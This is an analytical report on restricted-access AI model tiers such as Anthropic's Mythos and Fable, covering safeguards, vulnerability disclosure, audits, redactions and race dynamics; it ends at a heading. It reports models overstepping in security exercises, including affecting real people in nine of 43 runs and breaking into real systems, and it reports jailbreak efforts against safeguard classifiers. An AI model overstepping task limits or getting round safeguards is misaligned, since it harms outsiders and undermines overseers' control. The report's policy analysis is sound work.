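In 2015 researchers described an attack called Logjam, in which an attacker on the network altered the opening messages between a browser and a server so that they used an export-grade key, then broke the key and read the traffic. After a week of preparatory computing, breaking each connection took about a minute. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable at first, and the victims included Americans whose browsers supported strong encryption.

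AI developers also run strong and weak protections side by side, but the restricted version usually has fewer safeguards. An attacker who steals an approved customer's login could get a model that answers requests the public version would block. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), customers must replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December even the program's lowest level will no longer allow long-lived keys. Otherwise, old keys may keep working after they are no longer needed, as the export-grade code did.

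### Mythos and Fable

In April 2026 the public had no counterpart to Mythos Preview. Fable 5 became publicly available nine weeks later, on 9 June. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests. These screened for risky requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered any flagged requests, which Anthropic said happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

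| Release | Restricted version | Public version | Main published safety and cyber results |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | None | Cyber results for Mythos |
| June | Mythos 5, with cyber safeguards lifted | Fable 5, which passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8 | Alignment for Mythos, resistance to misuse for Fable |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | Fable 5.1, with adjusted safeguards | 61.7% on a cyberattack test for Mythos |
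| November | Mythos 5.2 | Fable 5.2, which usually passes cyber requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5 | 76.3% on the same test for Mythos |

The scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which gives no score for Fable on that test. In June, the classifiers had stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on Anthropic's cyber tests.

Anthropic ran its June alignment assessment on Mythos 5 and said Fable 5's result would be similar, since the two shared a model. That is reasonable for the model itself, but Fable's users get a combination of two models, and a long task may switch from one to the other partway through. Testers should also check the product as the public uses it, including whether an attacker could gain anything by deliberately triggering the switch. Anthropic found that earlier public models were easier to jailbreak than Fable 5, which makes that check important.

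Outsiders tested Fable 5's safeguards more directly. A bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak (a single method that unlocks many kinds of forbidden request) in more than 1,000 hours of attempts, but Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Three days after the launch, Anthropic switched off both models in response to the US government's directive over a reported jailbreak.

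A week before the launch, Anthropic said it didn't yet have the safeguards needed for a general release. It may have finished its tests in that week. But it doesn't seem to have published in advance the standard its safeguards had to meet, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the safeguards had improved or Anthropic had lowered the standard.

The June shutdown also showed that the public can lose out when officials distrust a safeguard. The public waited five days longer for Fable 5 than some US organisations did for Mythos 5. After its return, Fable 5 passed some routine coding and debugging to Opus 4.8, according to RANE (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic adjusted the safeguards again when it released Fable 5.1 in September.

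The public therefore gets the same alignment training as the restricted tier, along with stricter misuse safeguards. That doesn't show the tier paid for either, and Anthropic would presumably have aligned its main model anyway. The tier most clearly helped by giving Anthropic time to work on Fable's classifiers while it sold Mythos Preview to vetted customers. It is less clear that the public benefits from Claude Gov and other versions for classified networks, because work on a separate version doesn't automatically carry over to public models.

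### How many flaws did Glasswing fix?

A restricted model can also help people who never use it, because they benefit when they update software it helped to fix. When Mozilla tested Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026)).

The total is much harder to establish. Anthropic said in October that Glasswing had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic's scans of open-source software found about 5,500 more, and more than 33,000 of the combined total had so far been rated high or critical. Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher because only some partners had answered its survey. However,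 partners that found many vulnerabilities may have been more likely to answer, so this estimate may be too high. Anthropic did not say in the announcement how many vulnerabilities had been fixed.

Anthropic (2026) does count fixes for its own scans of open-source software. The table's May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which reproduces them from Anthropic's page.

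| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Vulnerabilities patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Critics use a lower figure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes among 37,966 findings. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 are marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while maintainers have released repairs for 629, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger number better measures what the public received, although many users may not have installed the repairs. The 37,966 findings are also a poor denominator because they include suspected flaws that nobody has checked.

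VulnCheck also reported that only 15 more fixes had appeared since September. Anthropic's broader count rose by 208, from 421 to 629. Even at that faster pace, maintainers would need three to four years to clear the 4,458 reported but unpatched flaws. They will never fix some of these flaws, because not every report describes a real danger. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as low severity and had nine still to assess.

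Severity ratings need similar care. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' for findings that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but anyone can check the comparison against Anthropic's ledger.

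VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that Anthropic was credited with finding, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. This is weak evidence either way, because attackers may have had no use for the other 440, or users may have patched them in time.

Firefox's 271 fixes and the 629 in open-source software add up to about 900, if the two lists don't overlap. The total for software the public uses is probably much higher because, as Cornelißen noted, partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products quietly, and outsiders can't count those fixes. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier objected in May that Anthropic was withholding details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic had a good reason to wait, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but that reason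 doesn't apply to a count of repairs.

### Who is left exposed

A security patch can endanger people who are slow to install it. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, then attack computers that still run the old one. AI makes this faster. A Glasswing partner might update its machines in two days, while a small clinic waits two months for its software supplier. The clinic would be safer once it updated, but more exposed for most of those two months. Anthropic warned of new risks while developers find flaws quickly but patch them slowly. Some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

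Excluded defenders also have weaker tools. In one test of simulated attacks, Anthropic's safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for ordinary users of Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for users with Defense Access, the first level of the company's verification program. They blocked none for users with Red Team Access, and the model completed 34. A hospital that only wants to repair its own systems may not need to carry out such tasks, but an independent researcher trying to prove that a flaw is real might.

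Individuals can't apply for Red Team Access. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. These requirements are sensible ways to keep criminals out, but they also exclude some skilled people. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two weeks, though high demand was causing delays in late 2026.

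A defender's location also matters. Techzine reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Glasswing, but the June directive showed that a defender abroad could lose the model overnight for reasons unrelated to its own conduct.

In August Anthropic started offering more defenders the results of Claude Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. According to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), business customers could have it scan their code and suggest repairs, and security companies could build it into their products. Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits for open-source security. Code scanning helps a small software company more than a clinic, which mostly runs programs that others wrote. The clinic depends on those suppliers to use the tool and on someone to install the repairs.

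Even with these gaps, a general release without safeguards may not have been better, since attackers would have got the model too. The tier probably left most users of the repaired software better off than if Anthropic had kept the model entirely private. Those with the most reason to complain are defenders whom Anthropic could have vetted safely but didn't, and users who learn of a flaw only after attackers do.

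### Telling spillover from marketing

Developers can truthfully announce large numbers that say little about public safety. The table pairs some likely announcements with better evidence.

| Announcement | Evidence that the public benefits |
|---|---|
| The public model shares the restricted model's safety training | Results for both products on the same tests, including any switch to an older model |
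| Partners found thousands of flaws | The number repaired, and how many users have installed the repairs |
| Most of the flaws were serious | Ratings by the people who maintain the software |
| Safeguards are now strong enough for a general release | A pass mark published before the tests, with results from outside testers |
| Smaller defenders can take part | Approvals, refusals and waiting times by size of organisation and country |

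Even good results don't show that the tier caused them. The green-building study compared cities that had the rules with similar cities that didn't. An AI researcher could similarly test the safety of two developers' public models, then repeat the tests after one developer joins a restricted tier. If both improve by the same amount, the tier probably had little effect. With so few frontier developers, one such comparison couldn't prove the tier's effect, but it would be more convincing if the improvement appeared in the safeguards the tier had paid for.

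## Deciding what outsiders may see

People need test results to compare developers' safety, and very few people see the results for restricted models. A restricted tier can give the government more information than it had before while leaving everyone else with less.

### Four audiences

A developer can share information with its customers that it withholds from the public. The table separates four audiences. A cleared evaluator is a tester with permission to handle classified information, usually a government employee. An independent auditor works for neither the developer nor the government.

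| Audience | What it can learn about a restricted model | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer | How the model does on the buyer's own work, and what it refuses | Training methods, unreleased successors, other customers' incidents |
| A cleared evaluator | Results on secret tests, sometimes with safeguards switched off | How the developer makes its safety decisions |
| An independent auditor | Internal data, documents and staff, as far as the developer agrees | Classified versions and how agencies use them |
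| The public | Published results, prices and known incidents | Most of the evidence behind the published results |

Buyers know the most about how their own copies of a model are used. Anthropic couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts to Claude Gov, so even an auditor with full access to Anthropic's offices could not have found out how the military was using the model.

But each buyer sees only the incidents in its own use of the model. Suppose a model's agents seriously overstep their instructions once in 10,000 tasks, and 200 approved partners run 1,000 tasks each. About 20 incidents will occur, but about 181 partners will see none and may conclude that the model is safe. The pattern becomes clear only if somebody collects the partners' reports.

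### Why silence stops being a warning

A public release produces a lot of evidence that nobody has to ask for. Researchers test the model, hobbyists try to jailbreak it, and customers complain. Gray Swan could publish cheating rates for Claude Fable because anyone can buy access to it. A restricted release produces much less such evidence, and many of the people with access have agreed to keep quiet.

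Meanwhile, the government's position improves because the June executive order lets a developer give officials a model before any partner gets it. Confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements apply to that access. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't require them to tell the public anything.

In 1981, the economists Grossman and Milgrom separately argued that a seller with good news will reveal it without being forced, because buyers assume the worst of a seller that stays silent. Secrecy rules weaken this pressure. Suppose 100 models go through safety tests, and 80 do well. If every developer can publish, the 80 good results are published, and readers know that the other 20 models did badly. If secrecy rules stop 40 of the 80 from being published, readers see no results for 60 models, of which only a third did badly.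 Readers can then no longer conclude that a model with no published results did badly, so the developers of the 20 that did badly benefit from rules meant for another purpose.

Officials who see all 100 results don't have this problem. They may not notice that anyone else does.

### The classified benchmark and the testing agreements

The order's classified benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. Officials have published neither the NSA's tests nor the threshold above which a model counts as covered.

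The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold, and that outsiders won't be able to comment on the criteria, though they usually can when federal agencies set standards. Developers outside the United States may also hesitate to hand a model to an American intelligence agency. The firm also warned that companies could come to feel obliged to join the voluntary arrangement.

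Even if the NSA announced which models were covered, buyers would learn little about safety, because the label means only that a model is good at hacking, not that the developer guards the weights well or that the model follows instructions. And since only the cyber tests affect a model's status, developers could put less effort into alignment, which is the multitask problem again.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body within the standards agency NIST, does broader testing. It has agreements with five developers that let it test their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, when CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The tests concentrate on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. CAISI said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations,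 some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

CAISI has published only a small share of that work. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart released detailed results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025, CAISI published a long and critical report on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone could download those models, so CAISI needed no agreement with DeepSeek and owed it no confidentiality. The public may therefore get a franker government assessment of a foreign competitor's model than of an American model that a government agency is about to buy.

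Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a government tester can publish bad news about a restricted model. On 4 August 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had misbehaved during a hacking exercise that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic and the institute each published a further investigation in October. The institute had a special reason to publish, because its own test had affected outsiders. Still, readers learned how often the model had overstepped, which is roughly what a potential buyer would want to know.

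### What the transparency laws reach

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model by the time they deploy it. Under the law, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. The law therefore covers a model like Mythos Preview, even though only about fifty organisations could use it at first.

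| | Restricted model sold to partners | Model used only inside the developer | Military version |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Covered, with a public report | Partly covered, through confidential summaries to the state | Covered, unless a federal contract strictly conflicts with the law |
| EU AI Act | Covered if the developer supplies it in the EU | Mostly outside the law until release | Outside the law if its purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security |

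As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law. But it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

California's military exception may let a federal agency remove the state's reporting duty for a model by writing a strict confidentiality clause into its contract. Developers can also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, although they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The duty to publish a new report applies to new or substantially modified models. A developer might argue that a version with fewer refusals is neither, which would exempt much of what developers were selling through restricted tiers in December.

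Large developers send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they have assessed for their internal models. The state exempts these summaries from public records requests. European law similarly directs most of the detailed paperwork on general-purpose models to regulators, not to the public. Under both laws, some officials therefore learn more than anyone else does.

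The state laws may not last in their present form. Ropes & Gray noted that President Trump had told federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI regulation.

Developers sometimes disclose more than these duties require. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, revealed an unreleased model called Model 2, which was more capable than Mythos 5 and which employees already used heavily, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company also raised its rating for the risk that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". The public version of the report was redacted, and what happened to the redacted material is the best available test of how much redaction matters.

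### What METR saw and what readers got

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, published a review of part of that report in October 2026 and two more pieces of work on Anthropic in November. All of this work concerned models that outsiders couldn't buy, though none of it concerned a classified version. The developer controlled the evidence, as it would in a restricted tier.

For the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked the review, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low, but they attributed this mostly to the limits of the models' abilities and little to safeguards or alignment training.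 They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Whatever their purpose, the redactions made the company look better.

METR got much more access for its November work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time evaluators between 12 August and 29 October, and that they held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. They saw internal benchmark scores and figures on computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The evaluators did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to.

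Anthropic estimated how much AI was speeding up its own research. It treats a doubling of the pace of progress from before AI began to help as the point where AI that improves itself may start to become a danger. In August it told the public that the speed-up was real "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

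The two versions don't contradict each other, but only readers of the private one could tell how close the judgment was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, and its staff did not all agree. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omitted this range and summarised the estimate as development "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

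Under the terms of access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether the redactions had affected its findings. METR used that right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It wrote that it had freely shared its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore check some claims more fully than others.

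| METR's conclusion | What an outside reader can check |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | A good deal, because METR gave the range and showed how other assumptions change it (1.1 to 2.9) |
| Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast overall | Only part, because the judgement also rests on redacted evidence |
| AI causes about 80% of the present speed-up | Very little, because this is METR's subjective estimate |
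| METR saw no bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up | Almost nothing, because Anthropic redacted the analysis |

The last row comes from Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Readers can examine the past trend fairly well, but they have to trust METR on whether it will continue, which is what a government planning for next year most needs to know. Brinsa quotes METR as writing that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

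A simple calculation shows the effect of that reliance. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% suspicion that a developer's safety claims are wrong. An evaluator who sees only the developer's own report would catch a wrong claim 30% of the time, and one with deep access would catch it 80% of the time. Either would wrongly flag a correct claim 10% of the time. After a clean verdict, the reader's suspicion should fall to 16% if the evaluator saw only the report and to 5% if the evaluator had deep access. If redactions hide which kind of evaluation took place, and both seem equally likely, suspicion should fall only to 11%, so the reader loses part of the benefit of deep access even though the evaluator did the work just as well.

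METR's statement about the redactions recovers some of that. In a similar statement in its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said it knew of no redacted information that had mattered to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. Readers can therefore see that the evidence behind the November findings was much less open. The subject probably explains most of the difference. The pilot asked whether AI agents inside the companies might escape control, while the November work dealt with how to speed up research, which competitors would be eager to learn.

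On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment came out, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said this conclusion was "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Outsiders cannot tell whether METR's work prompted the change.

Outside review can also help a developer find its own mistakes. In July, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and reported three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, staff found a set that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found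 nothing else as serious. Staff found the fourth case because they had to prepare files for an outside reviewer, so this benefit didn't depend on METR publishing anything.

### The case for secrecy

Some of this information would be dangerous to publish. A good test of hacking ability may contain working attacks on software that people still use. Publishing the test would also ruin it, since developers could train their models on the questions, on purpose or by accident. A foreign intelligence service could use detailed scores to work out which model was most worth stealing, and criminals could use a list of a safeguard's weak points to decide where to start.

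Training methods are harder to judge. Anthropic told METR that its redactions aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious concern for anyone worried about a race between developers, because published methods for faster research would reach every competitor, including those that spend least on safety. The information is also worth a lot of money. According to an Associated Press report that Brinsa cites, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, gave both reasons and conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. An outsider can't separate the safety motive from the commercial one, and perhaps the company can't either.

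Allowing redactions can also give an evaluator access to more evidence. Suppose there are ten important pieces of evidence. A developer with a right to redact shows the evaluator nine and lets it publish three, but without that right the developer shows only four, all of which the evaluator publishes. Redaction leaves the public with one fewer piece of evidence but a verdict based on nine pieces instead of four. Mowshowitz accepted a similar trade-off, writing that he would have preferred fewer redactions but would accept them if they were necessary to get the report. Someone who doesn't trust the evaluator would prefer the version without redactions, because all the evidence behind the verdict is public.

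These arguments apply to attack code, test questions, detailed weaknesses and training methods. They are much weaker for simpler facts, such as who tested a model, whether it met a pass mark set in advance, how many serious incidents customers reported and whether redactions affected the result. An enemy gains little from knowing, for example, that a model overstepped its instructions in nine runs out of 43.

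### What wartime secrecy did to later research

Secrecy can also slow the people it is meant to protect. During the Second World War, US officials could order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. The order halted examination of the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or applying for a patent abroad. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), the economist Daniel Gross studied more than 11,000 applications placed under these orders. Officials issued the orders most often in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and cancelled most of them when the war ended in 1945.

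This gave Gross something close to an experiment. Some inventions stayed secret for years and others didn't, and most of the secrecy orders ended at about the same time, for reasons unrelated to any single invention. Gross could also compare a company's later patents in the fields where it had received secrecy orders with its patents in other fields.

The orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. But affected companies shifted their patenting away from the fields where they had received orders, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, some fifteen years after most orders had ended. Secrecy also restricted commercial use of the inventions and reduced later work that built on them. Military demand for radar fell after the war anyway, so the study's conclusions depend on how well its comparisons account for such changes.

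A developer in a restricted tier might behave similarly. If officials tend to classify work on cyber safeguards, its researchers may choose topics they can publish on and discuss with colleagues elsewhere. The loss would be greater for safety research than for most other research, because competitors can easily adopt a published alignment method, and the public benefits when they do. The financial penalty for working on a secret subject is probably smaller than it was for wartime inventors, though, because they lost the chance to sell a patented product, whereas Anthropic could sell Mythos while keeping its methods secret.

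### Audits and procurement

Financial auditors read confidential accounts and publish an opinion that investors can use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue that openness alone can't create well-founded trust, because many safety details should stay confidential and require expertise to interpret. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

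The paper describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. AAL-2 requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. The paper calls for the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

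METR's October review relied on a single document from the developer, so it looks like AAL-1 or less. The November assessment had some of the access that AAL-2 calls for, but it covered only one question, not the whole company. A buyer that asked for AAL-2 for a whole company would therefore be asking for more than the most thorough published review of Anthropic has provided.

Brundage and colleagues also want governments to write audits into procurement, with especially strong requirements in areas such as health and defence, and to require explicit insurance for AI risks. For a restricted tier, their proposals suggest terms like these:

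- The auditor gives the full report to the developer's board and the responsible officials, and publishes a shorter version.
- The developer can correct errors and redact sensitive details, but can't block publication or choose a more agreeable auditor.
- The published version states what the auditor saw and whether redactions affected its conclusions, as METR's did.
- The findings lapse when the model or its safeguards change materially, as Anthropic's did several times in 2026.

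Classified versions need auditors with clearances, and the government decides who gets one. An agency that dislikes an auditor's findings could decline to renew the auditor's access. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the developer's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Fewer people would then need clearances, but the government would still choose them. It would help to require an agency to give Congress its reasons before removing an auditor. Congress could also read what the public can't, and Mowshowitz has urged it to obtain METR's full report on Anthropic.

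Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that the science isn't yet advanced enough to support the talk of verifying and auditing. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, concludes that safety standards can't develop if everyone depends on opaque judgement.

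The objection applies mainly to alignment, since security is easier to check. A private opinion on alignment can't replace evidence that other researchers can debate, so buyers should push hardest for the publication of alignment evidence.

### The December deadline

Six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The deadline puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.)

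Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are due. The first audit contracts may therefore be signed before the standards the auditors are supposed to apply are ready, and a developer could settle for a narrow review in December. It would be sensible to let both sides reopen the scope once the standards exist.

The accord also covers only part of the restricted market. Four of the eight companies that the Pentagon approved for its classified networks in May are not on the list: Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle and Reflection. Amazon and Microsoft also host other companies' models, so they may matter even if a developer's own offices pass every check.

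Hiring an auditor doesn't oblige anyone to publish the result. If the reports go only to the company and the task force, the accord will widen the gap between what the government knows and what everyone else knows. Officials could prevent much of this by requiring each company to name its auditor, describe the audit's scope and publish a one-page opinion.

### Publishing later

Secrets also lose value over time, so a developer could publish its evidence after a delay. Security researchers already do this with software flaws. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

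Suppose that publishing the evidence behind an assessment today would cost $40 million in lost advantage and added risk, and that this cost halves every three months. Suppose also that outside scrutiny is worth $10 million today, and that its value halves every twelve months. Publishing does more harm than good at first, but after eight months both figures have fallen to about $6.3 million, and publishing is worthwhile from then on.

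Delaying publication works only because the information becomes safe to release faster than scrutiny of it loses value. If the value of scrutiny also halved every three months, publication would never do more good than harm. Warnings about a model that customers are using now lose their value quickly, so they should be published at once, in summary if necessary. Evidence about whether a developer's past safety claims were accurate keeps its value much longer. If Anthropic had agreed in August to release the private version of its risk report the following spring, readers could have compared "not yet by a factor of 2" with the company's own estimate, and the people drafting the public version would have known that readers would make that comparison.

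A contract should set the publication date before anyone knows the results, and an official or auditor who wants to extend the secrecy should have to give a reason each time. Otherwise a developer will tend to release its good results and withhold its bad ones as still sensitive.

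## Estimating the effect on the race between developers

Secrecy also affects what developers know about each other, which can change how hard they race. A restricted tier could slow the race by making it less valuable to reach the public first, or speed it up by giving developers government approval to compete for. So far the effect on research has probably been small, because the restrictions of 2026 delayed sales but did not stop developers from building.

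### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

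Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where the "enmity" e measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The larger µ is, the more the outcome of the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n, a disaster is more likely by the amount of the cut. The gain and the loss balance at:

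s = µ/(e × n)

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but it can be only as careful as its lead allows:

s = lead/e

If the leading team were any more careful, the second team would have a reason to take less care and overtake it. In both formulas, s can't exceed 1. The table shows the chance of a disaster when µ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
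|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |

More teams and better information usually raise the danger here. But if µ is 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

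The model has one race and one decisive winner, while real developers overtake each other every few months. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some idea of how people behave in a longer race with repeated choices. Participants moved forward one step per round if they chose safe development and 1.5 steps if they chose unsafe development. Their choices depended partly on their appetite for risk, but also on their early habits, their opponent's behaviour and whether they had fallen behind. Companies may behave differently, but the result suggests a danger in holding back one developer while its rivals carry on.

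### How a tier changes the prize

A restricted tier mainly changes e in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If vetted customers get every strong model first, a developer gains less by beating its rivals to the public, so e falls. Lowering e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 53% to 32% for three fully informed teams. If the first developer to satisfy officials gets a lasting advantage, e rises instead.

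Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much a commercial prize might matter. In Gan's model, three developers each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI models more capable. A developer that gets ahead is more likely to win the prize, but a catastrophe at any one developer ruins all three. In the baseline, the prize is half of the value at stake for the developers.

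| Prize as a share of the value at stake | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 49% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 95% | 81% |

These figures are illustrative, and the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and chose the strength of the competition so that developers would spend half their compute on research.

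The government's own purchases probably can't change the prize this much, since they make up only 4% of the example developer's revenue, but its approval of other customers could. Officials can limit that effect by admitting every developer that meets the standard, no matter when. Developers have a reason to rush if officials approve only the first to qualify, or let it become so embedded that later entrants have no chance. A tier with few qualified suppliers may slow the race in both models, but it leaves the buyer with less choice.

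Officials should also avoid delaying one developer alone. With Gan's numbers, falling a month behind two equal rivals lowers a developer's chance of winning the prize from 33.3% to 31.7%. If all three lose a month, their chances stay the same.

The effect of secrecy is harder to predict. Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that a classified benchmark could make a race safer by hiding how close the rivals are. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They studied two firms that can change speed at any time. If either gets too far ahead of what safety research can handle, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Both firms race when the risk is low and restrain themselves when it is high, and in between either outcome is possible.

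In an extension, each firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys its model. A longer delay before deployment makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival finds out and responds.

The two models give different results because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so learning about a close rival can only make them less careful. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other, and each has more reason to hold back if it would soon notice the other speeding up. Leading developers compete repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to their situation. A long restricted stage could undermine mutual restraint if the developer keeps the AI model's existence quiet. Anthropic avoided much of this problem by announcing Mythos Preview.

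### What a delay costs

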